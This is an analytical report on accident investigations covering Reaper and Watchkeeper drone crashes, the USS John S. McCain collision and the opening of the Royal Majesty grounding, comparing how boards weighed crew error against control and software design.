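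On 25 June 2020, a Reaper pilot in Syracuse, New York, meant to push the flap lever forward after take-off but pulled the condition lever back instead. AviationPros' *Gone in 65 Seconds* (2021), a reprinted Stars and Stripes article about the Air Force's investigation, reports that the engine lost all power 44 seconds into the flight, at about 150 feet. The pilot then confused the levers again and pulled the flap lever all the way back, which pushed the aircraft down when it needed to glide. The drone struck the end of the runway 21 seconds after losing power.

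The two levers were an inch apart. Both had black handles with no distinguishing markings or colours, and the condition lever had no guard to prevent an accidental shutdown. The board blamed the pilot for misidentifying the lever and found that he had fixated on the heads-up display. It also named the console's design as a contributing factor. The board's president, Lieutenant Colonel Brian Prichard, wrote that an "inexperienced, fatigued, or confused crewmember" could easily mistake the levers. Yet the Syracuse crew had hundreds of flying hours, several recent flights and the required rest.

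The Seychelles board had instead found that the pilot's limited recent experience of launches contributed substantially to the same slip, since he had performed only one in the previous 30 days. The human factors it listed as causes or contributors all concerned the crew and its supervision, not the layout of the levers. Lack of practice may well have mattered in the Seychelles, but it is a poor explanation for Syracuse. Both accidents involved a pair of similar levers, one of which stops the engine, placed where a pilot reaches while looking at something else, an arrangement Chapanis had also found in bombers.

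### Stations with the wrong throttle settings

A lever can also send the wrong command when it is in the right position. The Air Force used the same type of control station for the Reaper and its smaller predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator, but technicians had to adjust the throttle when they switched a station from one aircraft to the other. The Reaper can reverse its propeller's thrust, normally to slow down on the ground. If the throttle settings are wrong, a lever position that should reduce power can instead reverse the thrust in flight.

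Contract technicians converted a station for Reaper flights the day before a training mission over the Nevada range on 5 December 2012. Two of them worked from the same manual, one at each console, and the technician at the pilot's console set up the throttle incorrectly. Some hours before the flight, another pilot checked the station alone and did not complete the throttle test. The mission pilot, who had arranged that check to save time, skipped the configuration checklist when he arrived and took control with the throttle still set up incorrectly.

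The mistake had no visible effect for almost an hour. The U.S. Air Force investigation found that the throttle commanded reverse thrust whenever it was not fully forward, but the autopilot's altitude-hold mode overrode the command. The pilot then switched off altitude hold to descend below cloud and pulled the throttle back. The propeller went into reverse and the nose dropped to 15 degrees below level. Automatic stall protection later pushed the nose down again while the pilot was typing, and he did not notice.

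When the pilot switched altitude hold back on, the aircraft flew normally, but a warning appeared, "Closed Loop Power – failed", that neither he, the sensor operator nor their instructor recognised. It came on because the engine's torque had briefly dropped to zero as the propeller changed from reverse to forward thrust. While following instructions to clear the warning, the pilot turned altitude hold off, which put the propeller into reverse again. He believed the engine was faulty and headed back early. About 12 minutes after the first reversal, the Reaper stalled, lost its link and crashed.

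This is close to what Bainbridge had warned about, because the automation hid a fault by compensating for it. It also made the fault hard to diagnose, because the effect came and went with two settings, throttle position and altitude hold, that the pilot had no reason to think were connected. Nothing on the aircraft was broken, so he could not have found the cause by looking for an engine fault.

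On 24 November 2015 a similar error destroyed a Reaper within moments of a handover. A New York Air National Guard crew was flying it in the US Central Command area, which covers the Middle East, when its generator failed, leaving only battery power. The aircraft was 80 minutes from the local crew that had launched it and 20 minutes from another, so under the rules the pilots had to divert to the closer one. The mission crew ran its emergency checklists and calculated that the batteries would last until landing.

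The new local crew took control at about 14,000 feet. The mission crew, still watching its own display, immediately saw "beta", which meant reverse thrust. The aircraft slowed to about 75 knots. The local crew sent a message asking the mission crew to "take it back", but the aircraft had already stalled and lost its link. It fell about 8,000 feet in less than a minute. The mission crew regained contact by satellite and found that all three flight-control units had failed, so the instructor pilot steered the aircraft into unpopulated ground. The local crew then wrote that "all of our detent calibrations were set wrong", meaning the settings that fix the throttle's positions.

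The U.S. Air Force board accepted this explanation, and the sudden reversal at the moment of transfer supports it. However, investigators could not interview the local crew, and nobody recovered the wreckage. They described two possible errors, a misplaced pin on the throttle or wrong settings in the station's computers, but did not establish which had occurred. They also could not explain why the crew had missed the error before accepting the aircraft.

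### What the boards blamed

| Crash | Main findings of cause | Other factors named | Attention to the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nogales, 2006 | Pilot skipped the checklist; instructor absent | Console lockups, poor maintenance, weak oversight | Asked for protection against accidental shutdown and for clearer warnings |
| Seychelles, 2012 | Pilot shut off the engine; crew did not lower the wheels | Pilot's limited recent practice at launches | Named no console feature as a cause or contributing factor |
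| Nevada, 2012 | Technicians misconfigured the throttle; pilot skipped a checklist and stalled the aircraft | Incomplete check by another pilot | Listed guidance for setting up stations as a further concern |
| Central Command area, 2015 | Local crew did not calibrate its station | Generator failure, which forced the diversion | Treated the wrong settings as the crew's failure |
| Syracuse, 2020 | Pilot mistook one lever for another | Fixation on the display; console design | Criticised the similar handles and missing guard |

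In every case the investigators named a person's act or omission as a cause, but they differed in how far they looked beyond it, partly because their investigations had different purposes. The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents and publishes recommendations. The Air Force boards conducted legal investigations, which establish facts and preserve evidence for lawsuits, claims and discipline. The Air Force runs separate safety investigations to recommend changes, and generally keeps their conclusions confidential. An Air Force board's report without a proposed redesign is therefore weak evidence that nobody asked for one.

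The checklists at Nogales and in Nevada would have worked if people had followed them, so it is reasonable to call the omissions causes. But a checklist is an unreliable safeguard when skipping it has no immediate effect. The Nevada pilot flew for almost an hour before the error became apparent, and the people who ran the Nogales station had grown used to working around its faults. A console that could not take control until its levers and throttle settings were correct would have protected the aircraft even if the crew forgot the checklist.

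These reports show that the condition lever's design let crews stop an engine by accident. Including the Coast Guard incident, this happened at least four times between 2004 and 2020, twice during a change of console and twice when a pilot reached for the flaps.

### How far redesign has removed the hazards

By October 2007 the NTSB knew of a proposed change that would block a transfer between consoles when their levers disagreed. It could not judge whether the change would work, because CBP and General Atomics had not released the design details. Even if it worked, the change would not have altered the neighbouring levers. The Syracuse crash showed that at least one Reaper station still had an unguarded condition lever 14 years after Nogales. The NTSB had asked for protection against accidental shutdowns, but it had sent that request to CBP, which had no authority over the Air Force's stations.

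The risk of leaving Predator settings on a Reaper station has probably fallen because the Air Force retired the MQ-1 Predator in 2018. Its technicians no longer need to convert stations between the two aircraft, but they still have to calibrate the throttles correctly.

General Atomics has also built a newer station for the MQ-9B, with flight displays based on those in piloted aircraft. Clearer engine data would have helped the Nogales pilot see what had happened. It would have helped the Syracuse pilot less, since he was already looking at his display when he pulled the wrong lever. A guard, a differently shaped handle or more space between the levers would address his mistake more directly.

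Automatic take-off gives pilots less to do by hand in the first minute of flight, when the Syracuse pilot made an error, but the position of the levers still matters. In February 2024 a Reaper crashed in Africa after its pilot failed to move the throttle fully forward during an automatic take-off, according to Torch's *Pilot error leads to MQ-9A crash*.

### A crash without crew error

The Reaper that crashed in the Mediterranean on 16 December 2024 is a useful comparison because its flight shared several features with the earlier accidents. The pilot at the controls had not been scheduled to fly but stepped in at a supervisor's request. He was briefing his replacement when the engine's torque fell from normal to zero within a second.

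The pilot advanced the throttle and got no response. The crew ran its emergency checklists and chose an airfield, but the pilot soon realised that the drone could not glide as far as land. The crew then switched consoles, as the Nogales pilot had done, in case the pilot's workstation was at fault, but Task & Purpose reports that this made no difference. The crew shut the engine down after a sensor detected metal particles in its oil, and the drone hit the sea 23 minutes after the first warning.

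Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2025) attributes the crash to a failure in the splined coupling assembly, which connects the engine to the propeller. Investigators suspected a retaining ring that had worn quickly in other Reapers, but nobody recovered the wreckage, so they could not establish why the assembly failed. They found no error by the crew, the mechanics or their leaders.

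The unscheduled pilot and the interrupted briefing were incidental to this accident, though they would have looked like obvious contributors if investigators had found a misplaced lever. Reaper crews change over on most long flights, so a recent or pending handover will appear in many accident reports whether or not it did any harm.

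## Drone crashes traced to automatic flight and the return to manual control

Automatic take-off avoids the kind of manual flying that went wrong in Syracuse, but the pilot must then take manual control, and the throttle lever may not match the power the automation has set. A Reaper crashed this way in Africa on 11 February 2024, 44 seconds after leaving the runway.

### Forty-four seconds in Africa

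The Reaper's Automatic Takeoff and Landing Capability (ATLC) sets the engine power without moving the throttle lever in the control station. The checklist therefore includes a step for pushing the lever to 100 percent just after the pilot engages the system. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident General Atomics MQ-9A Reaper 13-4231, Sunday 11 February 2024*, the crew neither completed this step nor called it out. The lever stayed at 0 percent, or idle, while the engine ran at full power and the aircraft took off.

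Twenty-one seconds after take-off, the pilot switched ATLC off and the engine dropped to the lever's setting. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa* reports that warnings of a rapid fall in engine performance appeared, though the aircraft kept climbing briefly as it slowed. About ten seconds after the switch, the sensor operator asked why the climb was so slow, and later assumed a mechanical failure. The pilot declared an emergency but began to advance the throttle only 22 seconds after switching ATLC off. The aircraft hit the ground a second later, with its wheels still retracting and its engine near idle.

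Investigators recreated the flight in a simulator and found that the pilot could probably have avoided the crash by restoring power within 18 seconds of taking manual control. The board considered that enough time to work out the problem and respond, and said the pilot should have put flying the aircraft ahead of the emergency call.

The simulator showed how long the aircraft could still be saved, but it is weaker evidence of how long a surprised crew needs, because investigators already knew that the throttle was the problem. When the sensor operator remarked on the slow climb, about eight of the 18 seconds remained. A pilot who is losing speed near the ground can push the throttle forward before knowing why, which supports the board's view. But this crew had just watched the aircraft take off at full power, so an engine failure was a natural guess, and they could not feel the aircraft slowing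 down.

The board named two causes, the missed checklist step and the late use of the throttle, and two substantial contributing factors. The first factor was poor coordination within the crew. Similar callsigns had left them unsure which data to load into the aircraft, and when a support officer tried to discuss the take-off figures, the pilot interrupted with "we'll get it on the roll". The second was switching ATLC off at low altitude, which left less time to recover. This broke no rule, and crews in the squadron had grown used to doing it because airspace limits at Cannon Air Force Base, in New Mexico, required them to turn soon after take-off.

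### Whether the mismatch was a cause

Neither list includes the throttle design, which let one switch take the engine from full power to idle. It counts as a contributing factor in the broad sense that Indonesian investigators used for Lion Air, but not if a cause has to be a departure from how things were meant to work. The system did what its designers intended, and the checklist covered the hazard.

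The existing rule has some merit. When a pilot takes over, the lever has to control the engine again, and setting the power to the lever's position is simple and easy to learn. A system that held full power regardless of the lever's position could confuse a pilot who pulled the lever back.

Designers have other ways to keep the lever and the power matched. On Boeing airliners the autothrottle moves the levers as it changes the power, so the two usually match when a pilot disconnects it. The Reaper's software could also block an automatic take-off, or the return to manual control, until the lever was forward. Such a check would need only the lever's position and the power that ATLC was commanding, which the checklist step left the pilot to compare.

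Six months earlier, the same rule had contributed to the destruction of a Reaper at Kanoya Air Base in Japan. On 22 August 2023 its crew intended to land automatically, but the aircraft was too high and the pilot took over. He touched down normally and pulled the throttle back to idle, as the procedure required. Three seconds later, according to the U.S. Air Force board, the station lost its radio link to the aircraft. The lost-link program set full power, and the aircraft took off again.

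The link came back six seconds after the Reaper left the ground. Control returned automatically to the pilot, whose throttle was still at idle, so the engine lost power and the aircraft stalled four seconds later. The pilot then pushed the throttle fully forward but also raised the nose steeply, which made the stall worse. The aircraft hit the runway 15 seconds after the link returned.

As a standard precaution against this, crews who lost the link were supposed to match the lever to the automatic power setting or switch off the ground antenna so that the link could not return. This pilot had more than 1,500 hours on the MQ-9 and knew about the second option, and the crew had been having link problems every day. The board named the loss of the link and the crew's failure to carry out the go-around procedure as the causes. It listed damaged and degraded link equipment, but not the throttle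 rule, as a contributing factor.

The Kanoya board also found that the crew had "overlooked" a warning, a category in the Defense Department's HFACS. The board's report defines this as accurately perceiving and understanding a warning, then disregarding it to deal with a more urgent threat. But according to the same report, the crew knew only that the aircraft was going around, not that it had entered its lost-link program. A researcher counting HFACS codes would record that the crew set aside a danger they understood, although the recordings suggest that they had misunderstood what was happening.

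Two crashes in six months suggest that the mismatch was more than one pilot's lapse. The Air Force appointed the Kanoya board in May 2024, three months after the crash in Africa, so the board's report came too late to warn that crew. A separate safety investigation may have raised the problem sooner.

### A stall after a handover

Taking manual control can also remove a protection the pilot still needs. AVweb's *Reaper Spins While Pilot Runs Checklist* describes an undated accident involving a pilot who had just received a Reaper from its launch crew. Confused about the autopilot's mode, the pilot disconnected it and continued the handover checklist. The aircraft was now in a manual landing mode with no stall protection, its nose 9.5 degrees above level and its engine at only 30 percent power.

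Over about two minutes, the station twice gave visible and audible stall warnings. The pilot eventually applied full power but did not lower the nose, and the aircraft spun into the ground. The co-pilots of Air France 447 had also lost their stall protection when automatic flight ended, although in their case a sensor fault had ended it.

The board blamed the pilot for putting the checklist ahead of flying the aircraft, while the board in Africa blamed a pilot for missing a checklist step. Both findings are reasonable, but they show how much a pilot has to do just after taking over. The checklist contains steps that prevent a crash, yet working through it can distract the pilot from the aircraft's speed.

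### How a Watchkeeper lands

Watchkeeper is an unarmed surveillance drone used by the British Army. Thales UK led the programme, and the Israeli company Elbit Systems was responsible for the aircraft. The drone has no manual landing mode. Operators send commands from a ground station, but an onboard computer moves the control surfaces and lands the aircraft. The crew can abort a landing, cut the engine, or set the computer in advance to ignore certain problems.

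The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) sets out the normal landing sequence:

1. At the "connect point", the last waypoint before the approach, the computer lowers the flaps and switches on two laser altimeters, which measure height by reflecting light off the ground. The aircraft then joins a three-degree descent path.
2. Between 500 and 2,000 metres from the touchdown point, the computer uses the lasers to correct its satellite-based height.
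3. At 7 metres, it halves the angle of descent and lines the aircraft up with the runway.
4. At 1 metre, it opens a "ground touch" window and begins checking for a touchdown. The usual signs are an upward jolt from the main wheels and a downward rotation of the nose.
5. It checks whether the aircraft has bounced. Once the motion settles, it records that the aircraft is on the ground.
6. It moves the tail surfaces to press the nose wheel onto the runway for steering, then sets the engine to idle. A hook catches a cable that stops the aircraft.

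The computer must not record a landing too early, because pressing the nose down, which is useful on a runway, is disastrous in the air. It detected landings from the aircraft's motion, without a switch on the main wheels like the one on the Hermes 450, Watchkeeper's forerunner. Thales told the inquiry that some of the Hermes 450's switches had failed, and that the rough airstrips Watchkeeper was meant to use would make damage more likely. Watchkeeper did have a switch on its nose wheel, which kept the laser and radar from operating on the ground, but the landing software did not use it.

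Other checks could stop a bad landing. For example, the computer would abort and fly another circuit if its height readings conflicted or if the touchdown sequence took longer than 2.8 seconds after the window opened. Crews could override some of these checks individually, or use "Master override" to cancel every automatic abort, leaving only their own abort command.

### West Wales, 2014

On 16 October 2014 a Watchkeeper was returning to West Wales Airport with thunderstorms forecast. According to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*, its civilian crew came from UAV Tactical Systems, a joint venture between Thales and Elbit. FlightGlobal reports that the crew feared a wet runway would disrupt the laser altimeters and trigger an unnecessary abort. They overrode the check for conflicting heights and then selected master override.

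Master override could also change the landing sequence. If the computer rejected the laser readings late in the approach, it opened the touchdown window at 20 metres instead of 1 metre, to allow for errors in the height measured by satellite. This left far more time for turbulence to produce movements that resembled a touchdown. The computer recorded a landing while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up, then pushed the nose down.

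The ground station indicated that the aircraft had landed. The crew learned of the crash only when somebody made a "crash" call on the airport's radio frequency. They tried to cut the engine, but they had already lost the data link.

### Boscombe Down, 2015

A second Watchkeeper crashed at Boscombe Down, in Wiltshire, on 2 November 2015. It had taken off in fog with visibility of 150 metres, and the weather had barely improved when it returned. The ground radar that helped guide landings was out of service, so the aircraft had to rely on satellite navigation.

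The lasers came on at the connect point, about 110 metres above the ground. Their effective range was 30 metres according to the technical manual and 50 metres according to the manufacturer. Their beams reflected off cloud just below the aircraft, producing height readings of less than a metre. The computer did not compare these readings with its other height measurements, so it opened the touchdown window. A ground-proximity check would have stopped the approach, but the crew had overridden it, following the published procedure for landing in low cloud.

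On the first approach, the window timed out and the computer aborted the landing. On the second, the aircraft pitched down sharply to reach its descent path, and the computer wrongly registered this as a touchdown followed by a bounce. The time limit triggered another abort. Both times the crew saw the message "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT", which did not indicate that the lasers were measuring the distance to a cloud. They then selected master override, which disabled the time limit.

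| Time | Height above ground | Computer | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:49:46.0 | 362 feet | The lasers read 0.34 and 0.94 metres. The touchdown window opens. | Reaches the connect point |
| 15:49:47.2 | | Records a touchdown, then a bounce | Pitches down to join the descent path |
| 15:49:48.8 | | The time limit expires, but the override blocks an abort. | Continues the approach |
| 15:49:49.5 | 325 feet | Records that the aircraft is on the ground | Continues the approach |
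| 15:50:25.5 | 136 feet | Rejects both lasers, but the override blocks an abort. | Continues the approach |
| 15:50:46.3 | 23 feet | Begins the actions that follow a landing | The tail surfaces start to push the nose down. |
| 15:50:48.0 | 0 | | Hits the ground, nose 35 degrees down |

For almost 57 seconds, the aircraft flew down its approach path while the computer registered it as already on the ground. The error did not affect the flight until 7 metres, when the next steps in the landing sequence began. The crew then had less than two seconds to react.

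The inquiry panel identified three causal factors: the use of laser heights at the connect point, the cloud there, and flawed software logic. The Register's headline, *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), fairly summarises these findings. The panel also called the crew's selection of master override premature and found no discussion of waiting for a gap in the weather, although the aircraft had fuel for several more hours. The captain had felt under pressure to land before the crew's duty period ended, but knew that plenty of it remained. The airfield would probably also have extended the crew's half-hour landing slot, since no other flights were due.

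### Who understood the landing logic

Turbulence triggered the crash in Wales and cloud triggered the one in Wiltshire, but the software had the same weakness in both. It could register a landing while the aircraft was still in the air, and master override removed the checks that might have caught the mistake. Britain's Military Aviation Authority issued safety advice in February 2015, after the first crash, and the Army resumed flying Watchkeeper in March. Thales gave a presentation on master override later that month and in June wrote a technical note on possible modifications. The software still had the weakness in November, and the inquiry into the first crash had not yet published its report.

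Few of the people running the flights were in a position to understand the problem. Thales was the design authority, but Elbit owned the specification describing the landing logic, and the panel could review that document only under supervision by Thales and UAV Tactical Systems. The Army's documents were inconsistent about when to apply overrides. Two of the individual overrides also had a known fault in which they were swapped, so that each affected the other's check.

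Supervision was also weak. The Defence Safety Authority (2016) listed 11 posts for which a Watchkeeper qualification was desirable, and nobody in those posts held one. The officer who authorised the flight had 435 hours on Watchkeeper but no training specific to authorising its flights, which the panel considered a contributory factor. The flying supervisor was not qualified on the aircraft and first heard about the landing trouble when the aircraft crashed.

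Thales had given an engineering reason for detecting touchdown with software. Its presentation also recommended master override when another circuit might increase the risk to life, a narrower use than at Boscombe Down. But the procedures encouraged crews to think that Watchkeeper could land safely in cloud. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’* reports that Thales and the Army described it as an all-weather aircraft. The panel concluded that it was unreasonable for an all-weather design to use laser readings at the connect point to open the touchdown window.

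### How investigators shaped the findings

Two more Watchkeepers crashed in 2017, one north of West Wales Airport on 3 February and the other over Cardigan Bay on 24 March. The orders that set up these inquiries help explain why British reports cover more than the crew's actions. The Defence Safety Authority (2019) told the panel for the February crash to check for similarities with the causes of the 2014 and 2015 accidents. The terms of reference in the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) included the same instruction and also required the panel to examine whether orders and procedures were appropriate and whether people had followed them.

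The American boards write their public reports mainly for legal purposes, so they naturally ask who departed from procedure. At Kanoya, the pilot was acting as his own operations supervisor because of low staffing. The board mentioned this in a few lines and found no evidence that it had mattered. The board may have been right, but the Boscombe Down panel investigated supervision in much more depth, checking the qualifications of people several levels above the crew.

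The aircraft also differ in the mistakes their operators can make. A Reaper pilot can leave the throttle in the wrong position, and a Watchkeeper operator cannot make a comparable mistake during landing. Any investigator would therefore probably find more pilot error in Reaper crashes.

American boards do not always blame pilots. Air Combat Command attributed another MQ-9 crash to an undetermined mechanical failure in the unit that controls fuel flow. The boards in these cases blamed broken equipment more readily than equipment that worked as designed but made mistakes likely or hard to correct, although the Syracuse board did criticise the console.

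A British panel might have listed the Reaper's throttle rule as a contributory factor in the Africa accident, since the panel's definition covers anything that made the accident more likely. An American board investigating the Boscombe Down accident might have cited the crew's decision to select master override after two unexplained aborts. Both findings would have been accurate, but they would have encouraged different remedies. The British panel recommended changing the software so that it could not record a landing while the aircraft was still in the air. Blaming the pilot in Africa for missing a checklist step mainly supports better training and stricter use of checklists, which would leave the next crew with the same throttle rule.

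## Investigations of ship collisions and groundings

The U.S. Navy and the NTSB both investigated the collision between the American destroyer USS John S. McCain and the tanker Alnic MC, whereas the British and American drone investigators examined different accidents. The Navy and the NTSB used much of the same recorded data but emphasised different causes.

Just before 5:24 a.m. on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into a tanker's path in the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest waterways. The ship's steering and engines were working throughout. The collision killed 10 of the destroyer's sailors and injured 48.

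### The touchscreen controls

In 2016 the McCain received new controls, Northrop Grumman's Integrated Bridge and Navigation System. The Navy wanted to put fewer sailors on each bridge. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, report that as few as three people on watch could navigate a destroyer with the system.

Two neighbouring stations on the bridge, the "helm" and the "lee helm", could each steer the ship and control its speed. Sailors set the speed with two touchscreen sliders, one for each propeller shaft. When the sliders were "ganged", or linked, moving one moved both. The crew could also steer from three other places, including an emergency station near the stern called aft steering. Each bridge screen showed which station had control, but only in a small box of green text slightly larger than ordinary print.

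In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to press buttons to transfer steering between them. In "backup manual mode", the system continuously offered control to the other stations, and sailors at any of them could take it without approval from sailors at the first. Designers allowed this so that sailors elsewhere could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

The written guidance treated computer-assisted steering as normal, but backup manual mode was common on the McCain and similar ships, according to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a digest of the official reports. The McCain's captain, Alfredo Sanchez, had come to distrust the automation. It issued 63 alerts that August, mostly about steering, and the crew usually cleared them quickly. After another false alarm at about 4:35 on the morning of the collision, he ordered backup manual mode. Like the Watchkeeper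 crews who selected master override, he removed a safeguard while trying to avoid trouble from an unreliable system.

### From the order to the collision

At about 5:19 Sanchez noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the speed at the same time. The helmsman had joined the Navy six months earlier and had steered the ship by himself only six times. He was holding the rudder slightly to the right to counter a current. Sanchez ordered the lee helmsman to take over speed control while the helmsman continued to steer. The crew had not discussed this change before entering the strait.

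Speed control had to be transferred separately for each shaft. The sailor supervising both stations transferred control of the port shaft to the lee helm, but around the same time steering moved there too, and neither helmsman noticed. With nobody holding the rudder to the right, the ship began to turn slowly left. The helmsman moved his wheel, got no response, and called out "loss of steering" at 5:20:39.

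Investigators never established who had transferred the steering. The three sailors at the controls denied doing it, but the system's logs showed no malfunction. The NTSB concluded that someone had probably taken control from the lee helm by mistake.

The helm had a red button that would have restored its control of the steering, and pressing it was the first step in the emergency procedure. The helmsman thought it would send control to aft steering. The officer in charge of the watch told him to go to the next step because she believed the ship was already in backup manual mode. The button's name, "emergency override to manual", makes her reasoning easier to understand because it describes a mode and doesn't indicate that the button also decides which station steers. The NTSB found that pressing the button would probably have prevented the collision.

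The crew then finished transferring control of the second shaft. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), Singapore's official report, explains that the transfer automatically unlinked the sliders, which then had to be linked again at the receiving station. The lee helmsman remembered ticking the box to link them, but the logs show that the shafts were still controlled separately.

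Just after 5:22 Sanchez ordered the ship to slow from about 20 knots to 10. The lee helmsman moved a slider, but only the port shaft slowed. At one point the commanded speeds were 44 revolutions a minute for the port shaft and 87 for the starboard, so the starboard propeller pushed the bow further left. The ship's course swung from 228 degrees at 5:21 to 194 degrees at 5:23.

Sanchez could see from an indicator that the rudders were centred and could not understand why the ship was turning. He and his second-in-command concentrated on the steering, which had produced many alarms before. Soule notes that the throttles stayed mismatched for more than a minute, although displays of propeller speed were visible from almost anywhere on the bridge.

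At 5:23:01 a sailor in aft steering pressed the red button there and gained control. Seconds later a sailor on the bridge pressed the bridge's button, meaning to send control aft, but instead took it back. Aft steering regained control at 5:23:27. Around this time the rudder moved 33 degrees to the left, which tightened the turn.

Official accounts differ on the cause of that movement. The Singapore investigators attributed it to a steering test, after which the aft crew failed to centre the rudder before changing modes. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the aft station was already set to 33 degrees left when it took control. If so, this was the same kind of mismatch between stations that shut down the border-patrol drone's engine at Nogales. The aft crew then steered right and nearly stopped the turn, but the tanker hit the destroyer's port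 side at 5:23:58.

### What the tanker's crew saw

The Alnic's captain expected the McCain to keep clear because it was overtaking him. When it turned, he assumed the fast warship was cutting across ahead of him. Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019) quotes a voice recorded on the tanker's bridge saying, "This guy thinks he can cut through." Unlike merchant ships, the destroyer was not broadcasting its identity and course by radio, and its crew did not radio a warning that they had lost steering.

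The tanker's engine order changed to half ahead only 14 seconds before impact. The Singapore investigators thought its captain should have sounded a warning, and that stopping earlier might have avoided or softened the collision. They also had another person play the captain in a simulator. Like the real captain, that person slowed down instead of turning, but ordered full astern. The test involved one person, so it shows little about how most captains would respond. The NTSB was more lenient and found that the tanker's captain could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time.

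### The Navy and the safety board

The U.S. Navy's *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017), issued ten weeks after the McCain collision, attributed it primarily to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". It called the crew's poor knowledge of the controls a major contributing factor. The Navy also faulted Sanchez for ignoring advice to bring in a larger, more specialised watch team before the ship entered the strait. He had delayed this to give the crew more sleep.

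The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) attributed the McCain collision to the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the crew's loss of situation awareness, their failure to follow the emergency procedure and the use of backup manual mode as contributing factors. One of the board's 27 findings, which are reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, was that the touchscreen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision", but the NTSB did not include the design in its formal statement of cause.

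The Navy's phrase "lack of procedural compliance" fits some of what happened. The crew skipped the first step of an emergency procedure, and Sanchez rejected sound advice about the watch team. But the phrase does not explain the original mistake well, because the ship's written procedures did not describe how to transfer control between bridge stations. The technical manual did not explain how to link the throttles or what the "ganged" indicator meant, and a sailor could qualify for the watch without showing that he could make a transfer.

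The lee helmsman and the sailor supervising him had come from a cruiser with different controls. The chief petty officer responsible for training them told a court that he himself had received at most an hour of instruction on the system. Fatigue added to these problems. According to Navy Times, the 14 people on the bridge had averaged 4.9 hours of rest in the previous day, and the lee helmsman had not slept the night before.

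The Navy's engineers and reviewers criticised the equipment more than the Navy did in its public statement. Miller and colleagues found that a Navy review of the 2017 collisions had described "known vulnerabilities" in how the system transferred steering and thrust. New instructions to destroyers warned of accidental transfers and required captains to split steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used the system. Sanchez had ordered the same split, though the NTSB criticised him for doing so close to other ships.

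The Navy nevertheless prosecuted both Sanchez and the chief petty officer, who pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. It had initially charged Sanchez with homicide. In 2019 a Navy spokesman still said that the navigation system had not played a major role. The Naval Safety Command's later account lists the system's design among the failures.

The NTSB's explanation covers more of the evidence because it accounts for both the crew's mistakes and why sailors with so little preparation were using controls that made those mistakes easy. The Navy's criticism of Sanchez still matters, since a more experienced team might have noticed the transfer or the mismatched shafts.

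### The return to physical throttles

In August 2019 the Navy decided to restore physical throttles on its destroyers with touchscreen controls. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that sailors overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls in surveys after the collision. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw ship programmes, called the touchscreen controls "overly complex" and said that no Navy specification had governed how shipbuilders designed a bridge.

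With a pair of levers, operators can see and feel whether the two shafts have the same setting. Schogol (2019), in *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers*, reports that the new levers could also be locked together and that the touchscreen would remain alongside them. The levers address the mismatch that sharpened the McCain's turn, but they would not have prevented the earlier transfer of steering to the lee helm. To address that problem, the NTSB recommended computer-assisted steering except in emergencies, clear written procedures for transfers, and training in which sailors had to demonstrate those procedures.

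The Navy planned to install the new controls first on the USS Ramage, in the summer of 2020. According to Miller and colleagues, it intended to refit 32 existing destroyers over about seven years and to fit the controls to newly built ones. The work was still under way in May 2023, when sailors from the USS Fitzgerald, which had a fatal collision two months before the McCain did, practised on the new controls in a Philadelphia laboratory. Sullivan (2023) wrote in *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* that their ship would not have the equipment until the following year.

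Eight years after the collision, the Navy's budget request for 2026 still included adding physical throttles to ships. HigherGov's *Surface Combatant HM&E* summarises the request but does not give the number of ships completed.

Even with levers, sailors who change ships, as two of the McCain's had, must still cope with different bridges. Larson (2022), in *Surface Ship Readiness and Sustainment*, counted 18 configurations of ship controls across the surface fleet. Defense Daily's *U.S. Navy Looks to Neck Down 18 Configurations of Ship Control Systems* reports that nine of them were in the McCain's class. In December 2021 the Navy set up an office to standardise bridges, partly in response to the 2017 collisions.

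### The Royal Majesty

The McCain's crew thought working equipment had failed, whereas officers on the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted equipment that had stopped working properly. For about 34 hours, the officers saw little on their displays to make them doubt it.

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Within an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known point, compass heading and speed through the water. This estimate did not account for wind or current, which were slowly pushing the ship sideways.

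The receiver gave a brief alarm and then displayed "DR" and "SOL", for dead reckoning and solution, in small type beside a position that kept updating normally. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not check for the mark. The autopilot kept steering by the false position, and the radar display showed the ship on its planned route.

The autopilot checked the GPS position against its own dead-reckoning estimate and would sound an alarm if the two differed too much. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations used the same heading and speed, so they agreed while the ship moved further off course.

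The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the same receiver. A separate radio-navigation receiver on the bridge, using signals from stations on land, could have revealed the error. The officers treated it as a backup and did not compare the two positions.

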